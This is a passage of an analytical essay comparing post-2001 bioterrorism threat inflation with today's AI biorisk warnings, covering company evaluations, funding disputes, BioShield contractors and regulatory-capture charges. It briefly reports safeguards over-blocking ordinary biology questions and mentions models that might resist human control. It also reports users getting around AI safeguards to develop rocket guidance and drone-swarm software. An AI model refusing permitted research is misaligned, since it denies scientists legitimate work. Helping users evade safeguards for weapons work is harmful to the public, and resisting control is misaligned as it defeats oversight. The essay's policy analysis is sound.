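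The letter is also more cautious than Bergen's use of it suggests. The signatories wrote that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but they called the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and claimed only that the trend was hard to dispute. They asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and said that support for it did not depend on any particular view of AI. The length of the list proves little about AI, because people who disagree about AI can still support screening. Danzig signed the letter, and so did Sayash Kapoor, a coauthor of *AI Snake Oil*.

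Some scholars would dispute Bergen's starting point. Harmouch (2026) argues in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction was real. American forces in Afghanistan found plans for nerve agents, laboratories, videotapes of experiments and evidence of ties to Pakistani nuclear scientists. Harmouch and Bergen can both be right, because Harmouch's evidence is mainly about ambition and Bergen's is mainly about results. If they are, the case for worrying about AI is stronger, because al-Qaeda, like Aum, would mainly have lacked competence.

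### Why developers and RAND rank biology high

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach High, its threshold for stronger biological safeguards. It said it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong those safeguards should be. It also admitted that its tests relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

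According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative told reporters that the safeguards would need "near perfection," because human reviewers must catch whatever the automated systems miss before it does harm. This reasoning rests mainly on how severe an attack could be, since OpenAI did not estimate how likely one was.

Anthropic argues in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that AI is a dual-use technology whose danger is hard to separate from its benefits, because the abilities that make it valuable to biologists could also help an attacker. Chivers (2026) reports in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* that a Google DeepMind researcher made the same point about the information used to make a vaccine.

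In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that over about nine months it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that these cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of research associated with hostile states that evade its controls. A company trying to frighten the public could have described these cases more dramatically. However, they are not good evidence for the usual warning about novices, because at least two of them involved researchers, and Anthropic acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine.

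RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, has made the fullest general argument, though its researchers disagree about how far the danger has come. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey make the stronger claim in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They dispute that a lack of tacit knowledge, or practical skill, will stop amateurs. Their cases include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and scientists' efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these they identify the elements of a successful technical project that a model can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about reconstructing a known virus, found the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user. With RAND's president, Jason Matheny, they wrote elsewhere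 that the remaining barriers "are falling apart," as quoted in Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism*.

Brent and McKelvey's argument has gaps. Their bomb-maker worked with chemicals, and his success may not carry over to biology, since Aum's chemists succeeded where its biologists failed. They also tested the models' advice, not whether a beginner could carry it out. And if scientists had already documented the steps, a determined reader might have found them without a model.

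A defender could reply that finding instructions is different from understanding them. A writer for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience could not make much sense of a protein's entry in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures. A chatbot can explain such an entry in plain language, so the writer thinks general models lower barriers that specialist tools leave in place. The writer also thought that using the information would still take an exhausting amount of effort.

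Steph Guerra, the biologist who led RAND's August 2026 report on the subject, told reporters that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). In an interview for RAND (2026), she divided the risk into help with acquiring a weapon, help with evading controls on materials, and the design of agents that do not exist in nature. Help with acquiring a weapon could include lowering what she called motivational barriers, a possibility that Zawahiri's memorandum supports.

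Guerra also explained why RAND plans for events at least ten times as deadly as COVID-19, which killed a confirmed seven million people. She pointed out that the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million in less than two years. This is good evidence that a disease can kill on that scale, but the pandemics she cited arose naturally, so they aren't evidence that a person could make such a disease.

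### What each difference would answer

Each of the four differences between biodefense and AI answers only part of the critique, which made separate claims about probability, consequences and money.

Private priority-setting matters mainly because companies and government agencies have different motives. Agencies can win larger budgets by making a threat look larger, whereas a company that warns about its own product risks losing customers and inviting regulation. On these incentives alone, executives have less reason to exaggerate than officials had. But a warning also advertises the model's power, and OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post that safety and security were becoming sectors that "will pencil out for investors."

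Even an executive with no such motive could overestimate the probability, as Cheney may sincerely have done. Executives also know more about their models than about terrorists, while planners after 2001 had intelligence about al-Qaeda's intentions but little reliable evidence of its abilities. The fact that companies set their own priorities weakens the suspicion behind the claim about probability but doesn't answer the claim itself. It doesn't address the claim about consequences, and it helps answer the claim about money only because companies have a reason to notice when they waste their own.

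Low cost is the best answer to the claim about money. If two measures would prevent attacks equally well and one costs a hundredth as much, the cheaper one is worth buying even if an attack is a hundredth as likely. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* uses similar reasoning when it defends its proposals as "high-return, low-cost." But we can't infer from a low price whether an attack is likely or how many people it would kill.

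The downside of the warnings also includes what governments do in response. In Bergen's account, the worst result of the earlier hype was a war, which would not appear in any biodefense budget. Public spending on AI and biology may also grow. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, made AI its sixteenth technology priority and called on the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. Some of that spending might also be worthwhile for natural outbreaks, but it would be public money rather than the companies' own.

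AI developers can answer Leitenberg's complaint about spending without threat analysis by pointing to measurements, which critics can dispute. These measurements address only one part of the claim about probability, an attacker's chance of success. A good measurement could just as easily show that the developers are wrong.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face also remains confidential, to prevent misuse. There are good reasons for this secrecy, as there were for intelligence after 2001, but it leaves the public relying on the judgment of the people giving the warning. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, question whether the published tests measure real danger.

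Rapid change in AI weakens the critics' argument from past experience, because models may increasingly supply the competence that earlier groups lacked. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, whose median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The chance of 25 years without such an epidemic would be about 93 percent at the lower yearly risk and about 69 percent at the higher one. The past record is therefore not enough to determine which figure is right, and it would not reveal a recent fivefold increase.

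But the appeal to rapid change is the easiest of the four to misuse, because people can use it to excuse any forecast that has not come true yet, including Epstein's in 2005. Expert agreement doesn't settle the matter either. Bettelheim and Owens report a 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70 percent thought AI meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two or three years. But the experts who expected an attack by 2013 were also well qualified. Rapid change is a reason to keep testing, but it does not make any particular prediction true.

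None of the four differences is evidence against the claim that officials overstated the consequences. Harris said in 2023 that AI-enabled biological weapons could threaten "the very existence of humanity" (quoted in CNAS 2024), and neither a company's motives nor the price of its tests makes that more or less plausible. Defenders have to rely on the history of natural pandemics, which supports RAND's estimate of the possible scale better than Harris's.

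The argument for precaution is strong when a safeguard is cheap and the danger could grow before anyone can measure it. A company may then reasonably install the safeguard without showing that an attack is likely, but the same argument cannot justify telling the public that one is. Anthropic observed that distinction in its September 2026 statement, but Brent and McKelvey's conclusion about existing models needs separate evidence.

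### The facts in dispute

Whether AI deserves different treatment depends on several questions of fact:

- Do the executives who warn about biological weapons gain more from the warnings than they lose, and would they give the same warnings if they gained nothing?
- Do the safeguards remain cheap once the count includes the research they obstruct and any public spending that the warnings help to justify?
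- Do people with little training get further in real laboratory work with a model than with the internet alone, and does the advantage extend to the steps at which earlier groups failed?
- Does anyone who intends mass killing now seek biological weapons, and does AI make more people willing to try?
- Are models improving fast enough in the relevant skills that last year's reassuring result no longer applies, and do companies relax their safeguards when the results are reassuring?

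## The case that the same error returns as a narrow choice of scenario

Someone can accept that AI raises the risk of a biological attack, and that testing for it is cheap, and still think AI companies are repeating a mistake that officials made after 2001. On this view, the mistake is to plan around one vivid scenario and neglect less frightening but more likely ones. The critics of biodefense made a similar claim about money, but for an AI company the scarce resource may be skilled testers and the weeks before a model's release.

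### Hersman and Nelson's argument

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), a TIME article, gives the fullest statement of this view. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. The article opens in 2023, when the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande carried a dozen test tubes into a government building beside the White House. He told officials that the tubes held the ingredients of a deadly pandemic and that a chatbot had given him the recipe.

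Hersman and Nelson agree that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have fallen, and they praise the companies for responding. But they complain that almost everyone now has the same attacker in mind, a "lone wolf virus terrorist." They think this leads companies to neglect states and organized terrorist groups, as well as chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person.

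They argue that tests about pandemic viruses cannot cover these other weapons because the technical steps are different. A model that is useless for growing a virus could still be very helpful for making a nerve agent. They want separate tests for each kind of weapon, and they object that some companies publish results on pandemics without saying whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack. Aum Shinrikyo's history supports them, because its chemical program worked while its biological program failed, and a safeguard that blocked only biological questions would not have hindered the chemical program.

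They also argue that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a company watching only for pandemics would miss the warning. This is plausible, but they give no example, and Aum moved in the opposite direction, from failed biological attacks to a chemical one.

They say the focus is narrow partly because companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand states and terrorist groups, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of their own models and of suspicious users. Another, practical reason is that a company can recruit beginners for an uplift study but not another country's weapons scientists. Capability thresholds also often describe an attacker with basic scientific training, and the tests are based on that description.

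Mauroni found the article interesting but doubted that the partnerships Hersman and Nelson propose between companies and government would ever exist. He discussed it alongside an article by Junaid Nabi, a RAND scientist, who makes nearly the opposite complaint. Nabi thinks that spending on natural pandemics, including an expansion of the national drug stockpile, crowds out work against deliberate attacks, such as tracking unusual purchases of equipment. Anyone whose priority gets too little money can say that another priority took it, but to support the accusation they have to show that money or people moved. American microbiologists tried to do this in 2005.

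### The dispute over research money in 2005

*An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005), signed by 758 people, appeared in Science on March 4, 2005. It protested to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, that research on a handful of possible bioweapons was taking money from work that mattered more to public health, such as research on tuberculosis. The signatories reported that since 2001, grants to study model microorganisms, the well-understood microbes used in much basic research, had fallen 41 percent, while grants that mentioned agents such as anthrax and plague had risen 1,500 percent. UCSF (2005) quoted one signatory, the microbiologist Carol Gross, who had kept her own grants but said that many excellent scientists had not. According to The Scientist, another 77 scientists who worked inside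 NIH joined the criticism.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that ran most of this research, published a detailed rebuttal two weeks later. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gave its own budgets and counts of research project grants:

| Fiscal year | Biodefense budget | Other budget | Biodefense grants | Other grants |
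|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $33 million | $1,744 million | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2005 (grants estimated) | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 887 | 3,280 |

NIAID's non-biodefense budget grew by about half in five years, as fast as the rest of NIH's budget. On these figures, biodefense did not take money from other research.

NIAID also found faults in the signatories' method. They looked at grants from only four review panels, though 21 panels reviewed research on bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 did in 2004. They searched the text of grant abstracts, and more abstracts contained the word "plague" than there were grants to study the plague bacterium. Some of the 1,500 percent rise may therefore have come from scientists who mentioned a fashionable pathogen in work they would have done anyway. The signatories also compared a five-year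 period with one eight months shorter. Correcting for that alone reduces the fall in grants for model microorganisms from 41 percent to about 32 percent, which is still large.

The rebuttal was not conclusive either. Between 2003 and 2005 the number of other grants fell by about 200 while the number of biodefense grants rose by about 400. NIAID blamed inflation and a flat budget, but the biodefense money was set aside, so the shortfall reduced the other grants. NIAID's totals could also hide losses in a small field such as basic bacteriology. Miller (2005) presented both sides' data in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, published in The Scientist, and concluded that it was "certainly not a clear picture."

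NIAID's main argument was that the administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefense, so without the biodefense spending NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003. If that is true, other researchers at NIH lost little, but the argument doesn't address whether the government should have spent the money on something else.

The proposed NIH budget for 2006 included $1.76 billion for biodefense research and $120 million for influenza, while health officials were warning that an influenza pandemic was almost inevitable. Even Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID, had said in February 2005 that a pandemic was a greater threat than bioterrorism. Bain and Cirincione (2006), in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, quote Leitenberg as saying that the government was using most of its relevant resources to prepare "for the wrong contingency."

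The comparison is imperfect because scientists could also study influenza with biodefense money. Leitenberg's judgment has held up fairly well, since neither the 2009 influenza pandemic nor COVID-19 was a terrorist attack. But people can easily choose the wrong scenario even when they have chosen the right general danger. The officials he cited were most worried about the H5N1 strain of bird flu, and the 2009 pandemic came from a different strain.

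Critics also thought the government was neglecting prevention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) calculated that less than 2 percent of federal spending related to biological weapons since 2001 had gone to stopping states and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using them. The rest went mostly to drugs, detection and preparation for the aftermath. In the center's table, the Postal Service, which had carried the anthrax letters, received about four times as much as the State Department. But the 2 percent figure probably understates prevention, because the table has no entry for the FBI or the intelligence agencies, and arrests and military action did more than any biodefense program to stop al-Qaeda's project.

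The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) traced the problem to worst-case planning. Officials had relied on exercises such as Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack, that often ignored the practical difficulties terrorists would face. The essay recommended assessments that considered political and social conditions as well as technical ones. Hersman and Nelson similarly call for a broader set of scenarios, informed by people who know about actual attackers.

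### What companies test for and what they have found

The early safety frameworks covered more than biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that they also covered cyberattacks, models that copy themselves without human help, and automated AI research. If the choice of scenario was too narrow, it was mainly too narrow within the category of weapons.

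Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the report that disclosed the five biological cases, supports that reading. In it, the company says the safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known bioweapons, because tests showed that those models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It no longer makes that claim about its current models. The company therefore did concentrate on the novice for a time, as Hersman and Nelson charge, and then widened its concern as its models improved.

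Some biosecurity specialists consider more than the lone attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a June 2025 roundtable where participants separated two risks. General chatbots may let more people attempt something dangerous, while specialized biological software may increase what experts can do. A company that tests only how much its chatbot helps beginners would miss the second risk.

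Most of the harm that companies have recorded so far is of other kinds. Anthropic's report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 includes completed cyber intrusions with many victims. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole mail from at least eight. Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters network took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

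In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts it had enough detail to assess thoroughly.

The ratio of 832 to five does not measure how much more common cyber misuse is than biological misuse, because the 832 are accounts, while the five biological cases are examples that Anthropic chose because they were notable. Victims of intrusions also complain, whereas a person asking dangerous questions about viruses may leave no trace outside the chat. All the figures come from one company, and the misuse it finds depends partly on where it looks. But even after a generous allowance for these problems, intrusions have caused a great deal of damage, and no biological attack is known to have used AI.

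The conventional-weapons cases are closer to Hersman and Nelson's argument. Anthropic describes six: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude, Anthropic's model, to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. In one of the Russian cases, a team of freelancers built software for a drone swarm that could select a human target and detonate without anyone's approval.

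None of the people in the six cases was a lone amateur. Anthropic says the weapon builders already had expertise and hardware, and it thinks several of the people had ties to their countries' defense industries or research institutions. They were the organized and state-linked users Hersman and Nelson said companies were overlooking. Anthropic says this category of misuse is new since its November 2025 report, and it only recently introduced classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development. The cases do not include chemical weapons, which Hersman and Nelson also worry about.

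### Severity and frequency

Defenders of the present ranking reply that companies should give priority to the worst outcomes rather than the most common ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, fears that there are many malicious people of ordinary ability and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it." Intrusions can be very costly, but most victims survive them.

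A rough calculation supports him. The forecasting survey's median was a 0.3 percent yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, which implies an average of at least 300 deaths a year. If such an epidemic typically killed seven million people, the confirmed toll of COVID-19, the average would be 21,000. Stolen passenger records and payment cards are unlikely to do comparable harm. The median could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but biology would probably still rank above data theft.

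The same arithmetic helped the critics of biodefense, though. Leitenberg pointed out that malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS together killed about five million people every year, far more than the expected toll of bioterrorism on almost any estimate. Defenders of biodefense had to explain why a government that could treat those diseases should prepare for a rare attack instead. AI companies have an easier task because they are choosing among the dangers that their own products might create, and testing less for biological weapons would not by itself reduce deaths from those diseases.

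Severity is a good reason to prioritize pandemics over most explosives and chemical weapons, which cannot spread from person to person. But it does not justify concentrating on novices, because a state laboratory or a well-funded group could cause an epidemic at least as deadly as one caused by a beginner, and is more likely to complete the work. The reply therefore addresses Hersman and Nelson's complaint about which weapons companies test for, but not their complaint about which attackers they consider.

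Biological attacks are also not always more severe than cyberattacks, because the worst cyberattacks can affect physical systems as well as steal data. In one of Anthropic's cases, intruders at an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Nobody reported injuries, and the claim may have been a boast.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (War on the Rocks), a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering argues that the choice of scenario matters less if the defenses overlap. The researcher expects AI to help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but not to invent entirely new ones or replace the materials a laboratory must buy. In that case, the main defense against an AI-assisted attack would be the ability to stop epidemics of known viruses, which would also help against natural outbreaks. This is a good argument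 about public spending, but it has less bearing on what a company should test, since a vaccine program does not show whether a model can help with a nerve agent.

### Whether biology displaced other testing

Hersman and Nelson show that companies say less about other weapons than about pandemics, but not that the focus on biology is the cause. A company may test for chemical weapons risks and keep the results confidential, or it may neglect those risks for unrelated reasons.

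Anthropic's record is consistent with its biology work either displacing work on other threats or helping it. The company introduced its classifiers for explosives and weapons development more than a year after it strengthened its biological ones, and after people had already used its models for such work. It might have acted sooner if biology had taken up less of its attention, but it may also have built the later classifiers faster because of what it had learned from the earlier ones. Anthropic says it has since updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous cyber users, and its testers have written new evaluations of weapons engineering and of finding people from fragmentary information. A company that had learned only about viruses would have been slower to do this, though Anthropic might have wanted such tools whatever it had done about biology.

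The NIAID dispute raises the question of whether testing for biological risk takes resources from other work. If alarm about biology leads a company to hire testers it would not otherwise have hired, other work loses nothing, as NIAID said of its other research. If the number of testers and the weeks before a release are fixed, every week spent on biology is taken from something else. That seems likely shortly before a release, while extra hiring is more likely over several years.

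Three kinds of records would help to settle the matter:

- **Staff.** Companies could report how many people work on each danger every year, including contractors, with chemical weapons and explosives counted separately from biology. Displacement would appear as a falling share of staff for other dangers while their risk stayed the same or grew. A fall in the actual number would be stronger evidence.
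- **Tests.** For every model, companies could list the tests they ran before release, the hours these took and the kind of attacker each test assumed, including tests whose results they keep confidential. This would show whether states and organized groups really receive less attention than novices.
- **Safeguards.** The useful dates are when a company first recorded a type of misuse and when it introduced a safeguard against it. If each new safeguard took less time to build than the one before, that would be evidence of reuse.

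The 2005 dispute also shows how such figures can mislead. If a company counts a joint set of chemical and biological questions as a biological test, it will seem to neglect chemistry, much as grants that mentioned plague seemed to be about plague. Comparisons should cover periods of equal length, or at least the same number of models. An outside body could collect the figures. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, already includes a survey of companies. It asks six questions about outside testing before release and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. The survey could ask for those answers separately for each danger, which would be a modest addition.

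## Who sets the priorities and what they gain

The case for treating AI differently rests partly on a contrast in motives that is weaker than it sounds. Agencies and contractors could gain from a larger biological threat, whereas an AI company can lose business by warning about its own product. But private companies also had a large stake in biodefense, and governments have helped to shape AI developers' priorities since at least 2023.

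### How an agent became a federal priority

Project BioShield is the clearest example from the years after 2001, because Congress wrote the steps into law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), the health department could use BioShield contracts only for products against agents that the Department of Homeland Security had determined to pose "a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security."

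By 2014 the list of these agents had 14 entries. It included anthrax, smallpox, plague, the Ebola virus and less familiar diseases such as glanders, as well as nerve agents, cyanide, and radiological and nuclear materials.

The test's wording sets no minimum probability, so on its face an agent could qualify because its release would be terrible, even if no terrorist had ever tried to get it. Homeland Security also carried out periodic assessments that compared the risks of different agents, but the Congressional Research Service treats these as separate from the determinations that made contracts possible. A National Academies committee reported in 2008 that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results of the first assessment.

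After a determination, the health department decided what to buy and how much. A working group from several departments, including Defense and Agriculture, coordinated the purchases.

Congress appropriated ten years of funding in the Homeland Security budget for 2004, months before it passed the act that set out how the health department could spend the money. Congress therefore settled the size of the program before anyone had worked through the list of threats.

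By 2014 the health department had used BioShield money for only five of the 14 listed threats, and about 91 percent of it had gone to anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin. Anthrax alone accounted for 44 percent. These figures don't include any drugs the department bought from the ordinary stockpile budget, but they suggest that the 2001 attacks and the old fear of smallpox influenced the spending more than a ranking of all the listed threats would have.

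### Contractors and the people who checked them

The money went to a small group of companies. The Congressional Research Service's figures for 2004 to 2014 give these totals:

| Company | Product | BioShield money |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent BioSolutions | Anthrax vaccine | $700 million |
| Cangene | Treatments for anthrax and botulism | $700 million |
| Bavarian Nordic | Smallpox vaccine | $652 million |
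| GlaxoSmithKline (formerly Human Genome Sciences) | Anthrax treatment | $530 million |
| SIGA Technologies | Smallpox drug | $433 million |
| Six others | Various | $294 million |

Emergent bought Cangene in early 2014, so one company then held contracts worth about 42 percent of the total.

Companies differed in how much they depended on the government. The drugs that Amgen and Pfizer sold to the stockpile already had ordinary medical uses, so a lower estimate of the terrorist threat would hardly have affected them. A company that made smallpox vaccine had almost no large customer besides the government. Congress created this dependence on purpose through BioShield, after the drug industry told it in 2003 that companies saw little reason to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in treatments for rare conditions. As a result, some companies would suffer badly if officials ever decided that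 the threat was smaller.

The New York Times reported in 2021 that Emergent's anthrax vaccines had taken up nearly half of the national stockpile's yearly budget for most of the previous decade. The country had run short of masks in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

None of this proves that a contractor ever changed a finding of material threat. A large threat also did not guarantee that a company would be paid. VaxGen won the first BioShield contract, worth $879 million, but kept only about $2 million after it missed its milestone. Companies had a clearer interest in the government's later decisions about whether to renew purchases.

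Several outside bodies, including Congress, could look for exaggeration. Congress moved or canceled about 40 percent of the BioShield money, but this changed how the government pursued its priority more than the priority itself. Of that $2.3 billion, about $1.8 billion went to developing more products of the same general kind, and only $137 million went to pandemic influenza.

GAO and the press had more success challenging BioWatch, because its failures left records. Estimates of what terrorists intended rested largely on secret intelligence, so outsiders could show that a defense didn't work much more easily than they could show that its purpose was mistaken. Spending continued even after GAO found in 1999 that nobody had prepared a proper threat analysis.

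### Who decides at an AI company

Safety frameworks give a single company the decisions that Congress had divided among departments, beginning with the choice of dangers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the most explicit criteria for choosing priorities. A danger gets its own thresholds if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could do before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three dangers met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up their own improvement.

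Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered both areas, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control.

OpenAI's criteria resemble the material threat test in that "plausible" requires someone to describe a path from the model to the harm, but not to estimate how often anyone would take it. BioShield has no counterpart to the measurability criterion, which requires the company to find some evidence about the model. That is more than Leitenberg found in 2005, but the criterion also favors dangers that testers already know how to test.

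In the 2025 versions, senior executives made the final decisions. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advised the company's leadership, and a board committee could review their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decided, and the company informed the board. None of these people was independent of the company the way Homeland Security was independent of VaxGen.

AI companies would not necessarily tend to exaggerate the risk. When Homeland Security found a material threat, it opened a market for countermeasures. When an AI company finds that its model has crossed a threshold, it has to pay for stronger safeguards and perhaps delay the release. A company that cared only about money would therefore set its thresholds high and interpret its test results leniently. It might still talk up the danger in speeches, because they cost little and advertise the model's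 power.

Readers who suspect that executives inflate the threat in public can compare their statements with their own companies' test results, while those who suspect that companies play it down can look at models that came close to a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted stronger biological safeguards without having established that they needed them, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that companies play down the threat.

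Outsiders take part in the tests, but they come from a small group. Calvin Zhang was at the data company Scale AI when he led a study of whether language models help novices with biology tasks on a computer. He has worked at OpenAI since June, according to the Hindustan Times. Such moves are normal in a young field and don't make the study wrong, but they leave fewer experts with no connection to a developer.

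Outsiders' access to information is also uneven. Companies publish summaries of their biological tests but withhold the questions and many details, and no body like GAO has a general right to their internal records. But anyone can open an account and question a released model, as Tech Against Terrorism did with 27 models. Nobody outside the government could check intelligence on al-Qaeda in a similar way. Public versions of models come with safeguards on, however, so this kind of testing shows only what a user can get out of the product. Only the company and its chosen testers learn what the model could do without those safeguards.

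### Scientists who disagree with the company

Private priorities have another consequence that biodefense did not. A company can refuse to help with research that is legal.

After Anthropic disclosed its five biological cases in September 2026, one scientist told the journal *Science* he was worried that companies like it "can decide whether they think that type of research should go on." The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against risky virus research, has little sympathy for this concern in *Anthropic Park 2*. He points out that the users in all five cases tried to hide their identity and get around the safeguards, which conscientious researchers don't usually do. He also doubts that academics would judge better, since some defended experiments he considers far more dangerous.

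Even if Wain-Hobson is right about those five users, the scientist may be right about the power. The virologist Angela Rasmussen makes the broader complaint in a satirical essay, *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026). She notes that institutions, local and federal authorities and sometimes international bodies all regulate virology, while people in AI doubt that virologists can be trusted to regulate themselves. The microbiologists who objected to NIH's priorities in 2005 could protest to a public official whom Congress could question, but when a classifier blocks a biologist's question, the biologist can complain only to the company.

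Customer complaints can be effective, however. The Hindustan Times reports that the first safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions. In August 2026 the company revised them, cutting false blocks by about 85 percent, and in September it began giving vetted life scientists more access. A government agency that had overestimated a threat would have had less reason to act so quickly.

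### What a warning costs and what it brings

Taking the threat seriously cost some revenue, because every blocked question drives away some paying researchers. Warnings can also affect a whole industry. The investor Gavin Baker argued in August 2026 that Dario Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and helped stir up opposition to data centers. Amodei replied that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that his messages had balanced risks and benefits about equally, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports.

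A company that persuades officials that its models are dangerous also gives them a reason to intervene. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply quickly only by switching both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around its safeguards. The concern was apparently not about biology, and the government later relented, but the order had still abruptly taken two of Anthropic's products off the market.

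The company has kept growing despite these costs. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, a period that included the shutdown. Demand for the company's coding tools drove part of the growth, and the figures are not evidence that warnings about pandemics attract customers. But the growth makes it harder to argue that only a sincere company would accept the costs of giving such warnings.

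Warnings may also help create a market for protection. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, in April 2026. In May it started the Rosalind Biodefense program, which supports vetted developers of pandemic preparedness tools and extends access to governments. Its June plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, argued that societies must build resilience faster than AI raises the risk. Google DeepMind has a biological resilience program with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and at least one startup, Radical Numerics, has built a model that it says can recognize pathogens engineered with AI.

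OpenAI is the closest parallel to the biodefense contractors, because it says that AI is making the biological threat worse and offers AI as part of the remedy. Both claims could be true, and a company that understands the problem may well be best placed to work on it, but the contractors could have said the same about anthrax.

The likeness is limited so far because BioShield provided the main income of some companies, whereas biodefense is a minor sideline for businesses that sell general-purpose models to millions of customers. OpenAI and Anthropic would be barely affected if governments lost interest in biological threats. A startup that sells only pathogen detection would be badly hurt, so its claims deserve more suspicion.

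### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025, replying to a post by the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as reported in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

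That May, Sacks had made a more precise version of the charge, with bioweapons as one of his examples. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article strongly on his side, he accepted that the risks were legitimate concerns but said that Anthropic kept choosing the most sensational version of them. This is an accusation of threat inflation in the strict sense, that the warnings go beyond the evidence. He concluded that the company did this because it had an agenda.

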